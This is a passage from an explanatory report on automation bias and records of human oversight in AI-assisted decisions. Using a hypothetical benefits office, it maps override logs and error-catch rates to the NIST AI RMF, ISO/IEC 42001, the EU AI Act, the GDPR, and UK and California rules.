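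Some professionals already worry about this. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, most UK interviewees agreed that clinicians should ultimately be responsible for what happens to patients. But one doctor, who signs the treatment orders, wondered how much responsibility developers should share when their system gives bad advice.

Sometimes the reviewer does deserve blame. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* argues that people may be negligent if they follow a system without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence. Whether a payslip is readily accessible depends on how long it takes to load and how many claims are waiting. The office could log both automatically, along with any on-screen warnings, so that the record describes the reviewer's working conditions as well as the reviewer.

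### Ways to limit the harm

An office can report override and error-catch rates by team and withhold individual figures from line managers. This makes surveillance less threatening and gives each caseworker less reason to invent overrides. But it also hides anyone who accepts every AI output, and it might weaken the accountability that helped the flight students. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* raises the related concern that clinicians may become less vigilant when responsibility is spread among several parties. A reasonable compromise would be to let a separate quality team see individual records and ask caseworkers how they reached a sample of their decisions, without passing names to managers. Caseworkers would still expect questions about accuracy, as the flight students did.

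The office should also promise not to discipline anyone over a single missed error. Reviewer A, who was much better than her colleague at recognising errors, still caught only 45% of them, so she would miss three in a row about 17% of the time. The promise shouldn't cover inventing a telephone call, which is dishonest whatever the outcome of the claim.

Consulting staff before the log goes live can improve the data and morale. Caseworkers know which documents load slowly and which reasons are missing from the list. They can also negotiate who will read their records and when the office will delete them. That agreement should be in writing, since staff have little incentive to enter their real reasons if a new manager can later use them for something else.

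None of this will help much if caseworkers don't have enough time. If the office allows 8 minutes for a review that takes 12, an accurate record will show unfinished reviews. A caseworker who expects to be criticized for them has a reason to make the record look better than the review was.

### What experiments have and haven't established

Experiments have shown that expecting to answer for accuracy can reduce students' errors, that extra work discourages people from correcting an AI, and that asking for reasons on both sides can improve decisions within a single session. The case against targets and staff surveillance in AI review rests mainly on argument, with some supporting evidence from Poland. The case for team-level reporting and consultation also rests mainly on argument. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, which matters for a log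 that will run for years.

The benefits office could test its own form by randomly assigning half its claims to each of two versions. One would ask reviewers for reasons only when they override the recommendation, and the other would ask for reasons on every decision. The office would plant invented claims with wrong recommendations in both halves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of planted errors caught, it would need about 160 planted errors for each version. At a total of 30 a month, that would take nearly 11 months, so several offices using the same system would do better to run the test together.

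## Where do these records fit in the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001?

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and ISO/IEC 42001 both give an organisation reasons to keep records of human oversight, but neither specifies what an override record should contain or how many errors reviewers should catch. The AI RMF is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and an independent body can certify that an organisation meets its requirements. The benefits office could use either or both, and would need mostly the same records in each case.

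### NIST's four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture, including who at the benefits office may override a recommendation. Map covers what the system is for, who uses it and whom it could harm. Measure covers testing and monitoring, such as estimating how often the recommendations are wrong. Manage covers acting on what the office has learned, for example by adding a warning to the screen or switching the system off.

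Each function has numbered subcategories, which describe outcomes and leave the method open. Under Map 3.5, for instance, processes for human oversight are defined, assessed and documented. An organisation could do that in one page or in a long manual. NIST says that the framework isn't a checklist and that organisations can select the subcategories that suit them. So an organisation that says it follows the AI RMF may have done a great deal about human oversight or almost nothing.

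A companion Playbook, also voluntary, suggests ways to achieve each outcome. NIST said on its website in mid-2026 that it was revising the 2023 framework and would update the Playbook afterwards, so the wording and numbering below may change.

### Where overrides come up

The office's written procedures fit Govern 3.2, which covers roles in overseeing AI, and Map 3.5, which covers defining, assessing and documenting human oversight processes. Assessment is the demanding part of Map 3.5, because an office can define and document a review process without ever testing it. Map 3.4 covers a similar assessment of whether users are proficient with the system. A training certificate is weak evidence of proficiency, and results on seeded cases would be better, at least for the team as a whole.

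Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring the AI system in use, which covers the inputs, model versions and recommendations in the log. Records of what caseworkers do with the recommendations fit less well, because a system can remain 90% accurate while the people checking it stop catching its errors.

The Playbook's most detailed advice on oversight comes under Measure 2.8, which covers transparency and accountability. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook page for this function, suggests keeping audit logs that people can use to look for sources of error and bias. It also suggests recording how much oversight people provide and keeping "statistics about downstream actions by end users and operators such as system overrides". The benefits office could satisfy the suggestion about statistics with a monthly count of 50 overrides. But Reviewers A and B would add equally to that count, even though A was mostly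 right and B overrode recommendations more or less at random.

Under Measure 4.2, the Playbook also suggests measuring the "frequency of AI systems' override decisions", evaluating the results and using them to make improvements. NIST probably means people overriding the system, because the rest of the entry is about users' feedback on whether the system works as intended. Read literally, though, the phrase could also refer to an AI system overriding a person, so an office that follows the suggestion should write down exactly what it counts.

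Neither suggestion includes comparing overrides with the right answers. However, the Playbook's entry on validity, Measure 2.5, warns about using an indicator as a stand-in for something hard to observe, and recommends demonstrating that the indicator measures what it is meant to measure (construct validity). NIST is referring to AI models, such as one that scores job applicants for "hireability", but the advice applies equally well to an override rate that an office presents as a measure of careful review.

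The error-catch rate probably fits best under Measure 1.2, which calls for an organisation to regularly assess whether its existing controls work. If the office relies on caseworkers to stop wrong recommendations, their review is a control, and the error-catch rate shows how well it works. Under Measure 1.1, an organisation should also document any risk it can't or won't measure. An office that can't afford blind re-review could at least record that it doesn't know its error-catch rate.

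Manage 2.4 calls for ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system that isn't performing as intended. It applies to the manager who suspends the software for a class of claims, not to the caseworker who overrides one recommendation. For these larger decisions, NIST's *Manage* suggests setting thresholds in advance, investigating root causes and preserving material for later legal or forensic review. The audit log is an obvious example of such material.

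Manage 4.1 is the only subcategory that mentions overrides by name, listing "appeal and override" among the mechanisms that a monitoring plan should contain. The Playbook's suggestions for Manage 4.1 cover monitoring, testing and feedback, but not overrides.

NIST addresses automation bias more directly in its 2024 profile for generative AI, AI 600-1, which applies the framework to systems such as language models. One of its 12 listed risks, "human-AI configuration", includes automation bias, over-reliance and the opposite problem of people rejecting good output. If the benefits office used a language model to draft its decision letters, the profile would give the office a specific reason to check whether caseworkers approve drafts without reading them.

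### The management system in ISO/IEC 42001

A management system is the set of policies, roles, records and regular checks an organisation uses to run and improve an activity. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the idea to AI, and any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt it. The Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), has the same text as the international one. According to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), European standards bodies also adopted the text unchanged in March 2026 and gave national bodies until September to do the same.

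The requirements follow the cycle of plan, do, check and act that management-system standards share. An organisation plans under clauses 4 to 7 by deciding what the system covers, assigning roles, assessing risks and choosing controls. It puts the controls into operation under clause 8 and checks the results under clause 9 through measurement, internal audit and a review by top management. It acts under clause 10 by fixing failures and their causes.

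An organisation must meet all of these clauses to conform, but it has more freedom over the 38 controls in Annex A. It compares its own controls with the list and writes a statement of applicability that justifies each control it includes or leaves out.

Control A.6.2.8 requires the organisation to decide at which stages of the system's life to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. It doesn't specify which events to log, so the benefits office could log every recommendation and software error but nothing the caseworkers did. A.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring, requires at least system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support, which also concern the software more than the people.

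Human review fits more naturally under the controls on responsible use. A.9.2 requires documented processes for using AI responsibly, and A.9.3 requires objectives for that use. A.9.4 requires the organisation to use the system according to its documentation. If the supplier's documentation requires a person to examine every refusal, an office whose caseworkers approve refusals without reading them is arguably breaching A.9.4, even if its log is complete.

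Clause 7.5 of ISO/IEC 42001 governs records and other documents that the standard requires or that the organisation considers necessary for the management system to work. If the office considers its decision log necessary, it has to keep the log available, protect its integrity, control changes to it, and decide how long to keep it. A hash chain is one way to protect the log, but the clause doesn't require any particular technique.

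Clause 8.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 may contain the most useful requirement for addressing automation bias. An organisation must monitor whether its controls are effective and consider corrective action if they don't achieve the intended results. The Bureau of Indian Standards includes a note to the definition of "control" saying that a control may not have the intended or assumed effect, as can happen with human review.

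Clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation choose what to measure, how and when, but requires methods that ensure valid results, where applicable. An auditor could use this requirement to challenge an office whose only evidence of effective review is its override rate.

### From record to requirement

The table shows where the benefits office's records fit best. Entries that begin with A are controls in Annex A, and the other ISO/IEC entries are clauses.

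| Record | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual on who reviews, overrides and escalates | Govern 3.2, Map 3.5 | 5.3, A.3.2, A.9.2 | Well |
| Caseworkers' training and test results | Map 3.4 | 7.2, A.4.6 | Well |
| Inputs, model versions and recommendations | Measure 2.4 | A.6.2.6, A.6.2.8 | Well |
| Acceptances, overrides and reasons | Measure 2.8, Manage 4.1 | 9.1, A.6.2.8 | Partly; the office decides whether to log them |
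| Error-catch rate | Measure 1.2 | 8.1, 9.1 | Partly; neither framework names this measure |
| Appeals and their outcomes | Measure 3.3, Manage 4.1 | A.8.3 | Well in NIST; A.8.3 covers reports of harm in general |
| Access rules, retention periods, copies of hashes | Playbook advice on Manage 2.4 | 7.5 | Well in ISO/IEC, loosely in NIST |
| Decision to suspend the system | Manage 2.4 | 8.1, A.9.4 | Well in NIST, loosely in ISO/IEC |
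| Internal audit report | Measure 1.3 | 9.2 | Well |
| Corrective action and the test of whether it worked | Manage 4.2, Manage 4.3 | 9.3, 10.2 | Well in ISO/IEC, loosely in NIST |

NIST's own crosswalk document pairs each AI RMF subcategory with parts of ISO/IEC 42001. NIST made it from the final draft of the standard, so an office should check every pairing against the published text. It also contains mistakes, such as titling the section on AI roles and responsibilities "Management review inputs". It mostly cites the guidance in Annex B, whose numbering matches that of the controls in Annex A, so B.6.2.8 is the guidance for A.6.2.8.

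The crosswalk pairs Measure 2.4 with clause 9.1, with operation and monitoring, and with event logs, as the table does. But it doesn't pair event logs with Map 3.5 or Measure 2.8, the subcategories most concerned with human oversight. It pairs Map 3.5 with development processes, technical documentation and information for users. If the benefits office designed its log from the crosswalk alone, it could easily treat logging as a way to monitor the software and leave out what caseworkers did.

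The crosswalk doesn't cite clause 8.1. It pairs clause 10.2, on corrective action, only with Manage 2.3, which is about previously unknown risks. Automation bias has been a known risk since the 1990s, so an office that wants its findings about reviewers to lead to corrective action will have to link the two itself.

### A falling error-catch rate

In March, the benefits office estimated that its caseworkers caught 30% of wrong recommendations, with a plausible range of 20% to 43%. Suppose it sets a limit for the whole team and will investigate if the estimate falls below 20%. The Playbook suggests defining acceptable limits for a system's performance, and clause 6.2 of the ISO/IEC standard requires measurable objectives where practicable, but the 20% figure is the office's own choice.

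In September, caseworkers override 30 recommendations. A quality team re-reviews all 30 and finds that 15 were right. It also re-reviews 300 of the 970 acceptances without seeing the original answers, and finds 27 wrong. At that rate, about 87 of the month's acceptances would be wrong.

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations (estimate) | 100 | 102 |
| Overrides | 50 | 30 |
| Overrides that were right | 30 | 15 |
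| Error-catch rate (estimate) | 30% | 15% |

The September estimate has a plausible range of about 11% to 20%, so the fall is probably not due to chance. The system makes about as many errors as before, so monitoring the software alone, under Measure 2.4, would have shown nothing wrong. The override statistics suggested under Measure 2.8 would have shown a drop, but a better model could have caused the same drop.

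ISO/IEC 42001 defines a nonconformity as a failure to fulfil a requirement. The office has one because it wrote the 20% limit into its own requirements. If it had required only that a caseworker review every recommendation, 1,000 signed-off decisions would have met that requirement in September, as they did in March. Clause 8.1 would still apply, but the office would find it hard to say that review had failed if it had never stated what review was meant to achieve.

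Clause 10.2 then requires the office first to correct the problem and deal with its consequences. The office corrects the 27 wrong acceptances and 15 wrong overrides it has found, and uses the log to look for other accepted claims where declared and payroll earnings differ, since these are most likely to contain more errors. The manager also suspends recommendations for new claims of this kind, which is a decision under Manage 2.4, and has caseworkers decide those claims from the papers.

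Next the office looks for the cause. According to the log, in March caseworkers opened the payslip in 30% of accepted claims with an earnings gap, but in September they did so in only 12%. In July, managers cut the time allowed for each review from 12 minutes to 8. Caseworkers confirm in interviews that they stopped opening payslips because the files take too long to load. Clause 10.2 also requires the office to consider whether similar problems exist elsewhere, and the office finds that its housing benefit team has the same 8-minute allowance.

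The office restores the 12 minutes for both teams. According to the Playbook's entry on Manage 4.2, an improvement may involve an organisation's procedures and not the model. That is the case here, since retraining the model would not have fixed the problem with the payslips.

The office can't close the finding yet, because clause 10.2 requires it to review whether the action worked. Three months later, it re-reviews another 300 acceptances. If the error-catch rate is still 15%, time pressure wasn't the main cause, or caseworkers have lost the habit of checking and need more than extra time to regain it. Either way, the office reports the trend to top management under clause 9.3 and keeps a record of the problem, what it did and the result.

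An office that followed only the NIST framework could take the same steps, but it could also stop after any of them and still say that it used the framework. An office that claims to conform to ISO/IEC 42001 has to complete all the steps when it finds a nonconformity.

### What the frameworks leave open

The AI RMF's subcategories and the clauses and controls of ISO/IEC 42001 contain no required field for overrides, no minimum error-catch rate and no test for automation bias. Annex B of the standard gives guidance on each control, but an organisation can modify that guidance or replace it with its own approach.

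There are good reasons for some of these omissions. Both frameworks cover everything from chatbots to factory robots, and a field for overrides makes no sense where nobody reviews individual outputs. A universal override rate would be worse than none, because the right rate depends on how accurate the system is and what the reviewer can find out. The lack of any test is harder to defend, because a framework could require every organisation that relies on human review to test it on some cases with known answers, and still let the organisation choose the cases and the pass mark.

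NIST's own research suggests that monitoring methods aren't yet settled. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops in spring 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six kinds, one of which, human factors, covers how people interact with a system. They call this area understudied. It had the widest range of unsolved problems of the six, and workshop participants gave it more attention than the published literature did.

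Participants said that organizations underuse telemetry, the data that software automatically collects about how people use it. One asked how to document changes in users' behavior caused by using AI systems, which is close to asking how to detect growing deference. The benefits office already has relevant telemetry in its review times and lists of opened documents. Pop-up surveys of caseworkers would probably work less well, since participants warned that people ignore them or answer only when unhappy.

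Rao and colleagues also report that organisations struggle to combine logs from software that runs in several places. In the benefits office, the supplier's server might log the recommendation while the office's own software logs the decision. The caseworker decided the part-time worker's claim 41 seconds after seeing the recommendation. If the supplier's clock had been a minute fast, the combined log would have shown her deciding before the recommendation appeared, and an auditor might have taken her refusal for an independent judgement. The office can prevent this by synchronising the clocks or taking both times from the same machine.

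Override records share other problems found in the study. Right answers are often late, expensive or unavailable, and participants wanted baselines and thresholds that would tell them when to act. Some mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data is easy to find. An office makes this mistake if it reports overrides because the log already counts them, but omits missed errors because it would have to look for them.

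The study collects the views of practitioners and researchers and doesn't test any monitoring method. It concentrates on generative AI, so some of the problems it describes may be less severe for a simple model that recommends granting or refusing a claim. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing as an open question. In the benefits office, the quality team could measure the error-catch rate every quarter, and the auditor could check how it did so.

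### What a certificate shows

ISO and IEC write the standard, but independent certification bodies audit organisations and issue the certificates. A certificate is evidence that an organisation has assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assessed their risks, audited itself and followed up the failures it found. Many organisations that use AI to recommend decisions do less than this, so a certificate has some value.

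An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that reviewers catch errors. The organisation decides which activities its management system covers, so the benefits office could obtain a certificate for its housing benefit software without changing how its income support caseworkers work. The organisation also decides which controls it needs, but it must justify its choices.

The Bureau of Indian Standards defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, which also leaves organisations room to choose what counts as success. Suppose one office plans for a caseworker to sign off every recommendation, and another plans for its caseworkers to catch at least 20% of wrong ones. The first office can report complete success even if its caseworkers catch only 5% of wrong recommendations. To know whether it has met its target,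 the second office has to find out the right answer in some cases.

A good certification auditor should ask the first office how signatures reduce the risk of wrong refusals, because the standard also requires the office to verify that its risk treatment is effective. But the standard does not require the auditor, or anyone else, to decide a claim a second time. Anyone who wants to know about a certified organisation's oversight should therefore ask for the scope of its certificate, its statement of applicability, its latest estimate of the error-catch rate, and the number of cases that estimate is based on.

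### Oregon's review form

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (16 June 2026) shows how an organisation can map human review to the NIST framework without measuring it. When a person reviews AI output, state agencies need to specify what that person must review, who may do it and who gives final approval. They should keep a log of reviews "if deemed appropriate", and a process for auditing that log if they consider it necessary.

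According to the guidance, existing approvals, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, are enough in many cases. In its example of a low-risk internal use, the reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong. Before releasing the output, reviewers should be able to say honestly, "if this is wrong, it's on me". For repetitive work, such as reading text from scanned pages, checking a sample may be enough.

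This is sensible for an internal summary of a meeting, where keeping a detailed log of every review would take more work than fixing the errors it caught would save. The benefits office's decisions affect people's rights and income, so they would not fit the low-risk example. For higher-risk uses, the State of Oregon asks agencies to identify risks and review requirements in more detail and to add concrete safeguards, but it doesn't say that the safeguards must include a log or a test of the reviewers.

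The form ends with a mapping to the AI RMF. The mapping cites Govern 1.5, 2.1, 2.3 and 3.2, which cover periodic review, roles, leadership and oversight arrangements, and Manage 2.4 and 4.1, which cover switching systems off and monitoring them after release. It cites nothing from Measure, so an agency could follow it completely, with a named reviewer accepting responsibility for every output, and never find out how many errors its reviewers miss. Adding Measure 1.2 and 2.8 for higher-risk uses would give agencies a reason to count overrides and test whether review works.

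## What records of human oversight does the law require?

The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which it explicitly requires the log to identify the people who check the results. Whether a benefits office, bank or hospital must log when staff accept or override a system's output depends on how courts and regulators interpret the Act's more general wording. These duties don't apply yet. Data protection law, which already applies, doesn't prescribe a log of reviews either, but an organisation that says a person made a decision may have to prove it.

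### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some are products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. Others are stand-alone systems used in areas listed in an annex to the Act. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* lists employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services among these areas. Public benefits count as essential services, so the invented office's software would be high-risk.

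The benefits office's system would be high-risk even though a caseworker makes the final decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 contain no exemption for systems with a human in the loop. The Act does exempt some systems that pose no significant risk, including some that only support an assessment a person has already completed. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise this exemption because providers judge for themselves whether they qualify, and because people can defer even to a system meant only to support them. The benefits office probably couldn't use the exemption, since it never covers systems that profile people, and automated assessment of someone's finances is likely to count as profiling.

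The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. It left the articles on logging and human oversight unchanged.

Older systems have more time to comply. If the benefits office starts using its software before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once the software's design changes significantly. But because the office is a public authority, it and its supplier must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. A private bank with an old, unchanged credit model has no such deadline.

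Providers and deployers must already take measures to help their staff understand AI. The July regulation relaxed this duty and made clear that they needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding. A training course for caseworkers could therefore satisfy the duty even if they caught no more errors afterwards.

### Does Article 12 cover overrides?

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after release, or help the deployer monitor its operation.

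The article lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Even these logs don't have to show whether the people verifying the result agreed with the system, what they examined or how long they took.

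A provider could argue that Article 12 doesn't cover overrides of other systems, because the legislators explicitly required a record of the people involved for only one kind of system. The general wording is also about tracing how the system functions, whereas an override is something a person does, often in separate casework software.

The argument for including overrides seems stronger. The biometric list is a minimum for one kind of system, so it doesn't narrow the general duty. A provider's monitoring after release must also let it evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can hardly judge this without knowing whether anyone ever overrides the system. Overrides are also a warning sign. If caseworkers suddenly reject a third of the recommended refusals, both the office and its supplier need to know.

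The same reasoning applies less clearly to acceptances, because the office could calculate their number by subtracting overrides from recommendations. The reasoning is even harder to extend to every document a caseworker opened.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, reads the article broadly. Its non-binding guide to record-keeping (AESIA, 2025) gives the example of a system that evaluates employees for promotion. To support monitoring after release, the guide suggests logging who took each action, the assessors' comments, the promotion decisions and the reasons for them. But its section on human oversight focuses on serious incidents, such as danger to a patient receiving insulin, and doesn't suggest checking whether reviewers defer to the system.

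The European Commission has not yet settled what records of human oversight the law requires. *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) covers only which systems are high-risk and leaves the requirements to later guidance. A cautious office would log when staff accept or override the AI's output from the start, since it can't add these records to old decisions afterwards.

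### The duties on human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable these overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to record whether the overseers did any of this.

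Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the benefits office, as the deployer, to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The office must also monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions and tell claimants that it uses the system.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for privacy professionals, warns that organisations tend to offer an org chart as evidence of oversight. It recommends being able to show who the reviewer is, what the reviewer is allowed to decide, what should trigger an intervention, how the reviewer escalates a case, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

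Article 86 of the Act can also create a need for records, because it gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions that significantly affect them. The office can't explain that role properly if it doesn't know whether the caseworker formed her own view or followed the system's output.

### Who keeps the log, and for how long

Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 19*, reproduced by activeMind.legal, sets this duty for providers, and Article 26 sets it for deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial services law requires.

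Keeping the logs for six months would have been enough for the part-time worker, who won his appeal seven weeks after the refusal, but not if his case had gone to court and taken a year. Six months is only a minimum, and a retention period appropriate to benefit decisions would have to allow for appeals.

The retention duty covers only logs that the system generates automatically. If the AI system recorded that caseworker R17 accepted the refusal at 10:06:12, that entry probably qualifies, but her typed note, "Payroll shows 1,400", may not. If the supplier's server stores the recommendations and the office's own software stores the decisions, the two organisations could delete their records on different dates, so their contract should set a single retention period.

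### What a harmonised standard changes

For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist for recruitment software. They found that the Act gives providers detailed duties but little practical guidance. The EU supplies that guidance mainly through harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, checks it against the Act, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

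A system that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, so authorities must treat it as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities.

If an authority doubts that the benefits system's log is adequate, a supplier that followed a harmonised standard can show that it did so, and the authority then has to explain why the log still falls short. Suppliers are free to comply in some other way, but they then have to justify their design from the broad wording of Article 12, as they would if there were no standard. If the standard covers the whole of Article 12 and doesn't mention acceptances, authorities will find it hard to object to a log that leaves them out.

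The presumption doesn't protect the benefits office in the same way. *Article 40*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies it to the requirements for high-risk systems, while the deployer's duties are in a different section of the Act. The July 2026 regulation requires the Commission to request standards for that section too, but the sentence that creates the presumption doesn't mention it. The office can't use its supplier's compliance as proof that its own caseworkers have enough time and authority.

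The European standards bodies plan to publish prEN 18229-1, which covers logging and human oversight, at the end of May 2027. The Commission would then have about six months to review it before the duties begin. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is no substitute, because the Commission says the goals of that standard differ from those of the quality management the Act requires.

### When a person's review counts under the GDPR

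The AI Act treats the benefits software as high-risk however carefully caseworkers check its recommendations, but their care can matter under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies. Article 22 of the GDPR in effect bans organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects by automated means alone, so whether the ban covers a decision can depend on how carefully a caseworker checked the recommendation. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

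The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, said in its *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision has to consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record in its data protection impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage. The assessment describes the process, so it wouldn't show whether a caseworker followed that process on a particular claim.

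Uber is one of two companies that have had to defend their processes in the Amsterdam courts. It deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber said that its risk team had investigated and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. The district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge.

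In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the district court found in 2021 that software had, without human involvement, deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it classified as invalid. Uber did have a review process and still lost, so a log of two sign-offs may not be enough without evidence of who the reviewers were and what they examined.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "automated decision" broadly in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could fulfil the AI Act's oversight duties and make its reviewers aware of automation bias, yet still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

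In the auditor's example, caseworkers accepted 355 of the 400 refusals the system recommended, or 89%. A claimant's lawyer could argue that the office draws strongly on the system. The office could reply that the system is usually right, but its reply would be stronger if it could show that caseworkers consulted other evidence and changed the outcome when that evidence contradicted the recommendation.

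### The rules in the UK and California

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. The statute now contains the test of meaningful human involvement, and anyone applying it must consider how far profiling determined the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

Failing the test usually has milder consequences than in the EU. An organisation can automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A UK benefits office could therefore lawfully refuse an ordinary income claim without meaningful review if it provided those safeguards. For a disability claim, it would also need explicit consent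 or a specific legal basis.

California's privacy regulations count a decision as having human involvement only if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. From 1 January 2027, businesses that make significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, without this involvement must notify people in advance and in many cases let them opt out. The regulations don't require a log of reviews, but a business that relies on its reviewers to be exempt from these requirements will need some evidence of what those reviewers do.

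The state's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply even when a system only helps a person decide. Employers must keep the data that goes into and comes out of these systems for four years, eight times the AI Act's minimum. They must also keep other records of their employment decisions, so an employer that logs its managers' overrides would probably have to keep those logs too.

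The tests of human involvement call for similar evidence:

| What the organisation may have to show | Where the question arises | Evidence in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer could change the decision | GDPR guidelines, ICO, California | Written authority; overrides that took effect |
| She understood the system's output | Uber ruling, California | Training; the team's results on seeded cases |
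| She considered other information | GDPR guidelines, ICO, California | Documents opened, calls, reasons |
| She reviewed the case before the decision took effect | ICO | Times of the review and the letter |
| The recommendation didn't largely settle the outcome | SCHUFA ruling | Initial views; override rates for refusals and grants |

The evidence on the part-time worker's claim is mixed, and a court could reasonably decide either way. R17 had the authority to decide and opened the payroll summary, but she quickly dropped her own view and gave no reason beyond the system's.

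### Does awareness of automation bias help?

The AI Act's approach to automation bias relies on people resisting it better once they know about it. The evidence for this is weak. The flight students knew that their aid could make mistakes, and the doctors in Pakistan had trained in evaluating a model's answers, yet wrong advice still misled many people in both groups. Awareness clearly isn't enough, but it may help a little. Neither experiment tested this by comparing people who had received a warning with people who hadn't.

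Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to try to meet the duty with a simple notice telling reviewers that people tend to over-rely on AI. They also point out that the Act gives the duty to the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload and training. When the benefits office cut its reviews from 12 minutes to 8, a notice from the provider could not have given caseworkers time to open the payslips.

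They respond by reading the duty more strictly. They argue that because Article 14 calls for effective oversight, providers must take measures that actually reduce automation bias. They think deployers share the duty, because Article 26 requires trained and supported staff. Both readings are plausible, but no court has considered them, because the duties don't apply yet.

The Act's cautious wording also has an advantage. If the legislators had required a particular remedy, they might have chosen to make reviewers judge each case before seeing the AI's recommendation, which didn't help the doctors classifying heart sounds. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research, so that the required measures change with the evidence. For now, the evidence might favour warnings about particular recommendations, like the traffic-light ratings that raised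 doctors' scores in the second Pakistani trial.

A provider that fears a fine for automation bias might also overcorrect by designing its screen to cast doubt on every recommendation. Wrong overrides would then harm the deployer and the claimants.

To enforce the duty, an authority might have to prove that automation bias had occurred. A single wrong decision rarely proves this, because the reviewer may have had another reason for it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine time stamps and the information reviewers received. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement experimentally would be ideal, but doubt that legislators would want to impose the cost. The cost needn't be very high. At 16 minutes each, the auditor's 149 blind re-reviews would take about 40 hours, plus the time to settle disagreements. The re-reviews would show how many errors the caseworkers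 missed, though not why.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to test a reviewer's decision against. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if it selects women at 80% or more of the rate for men. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the ratio is 75% and the system fails the provider's threshold. A reviewer might still reasonably consider the selection fair, since the difference is one person and a court would apply discrimination law instead of that threshold. It would be hard to tell whether a reviewer who accepted the shortlist had shown automation bias.

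### Can oversight rules make flawed systems easier to adopt?

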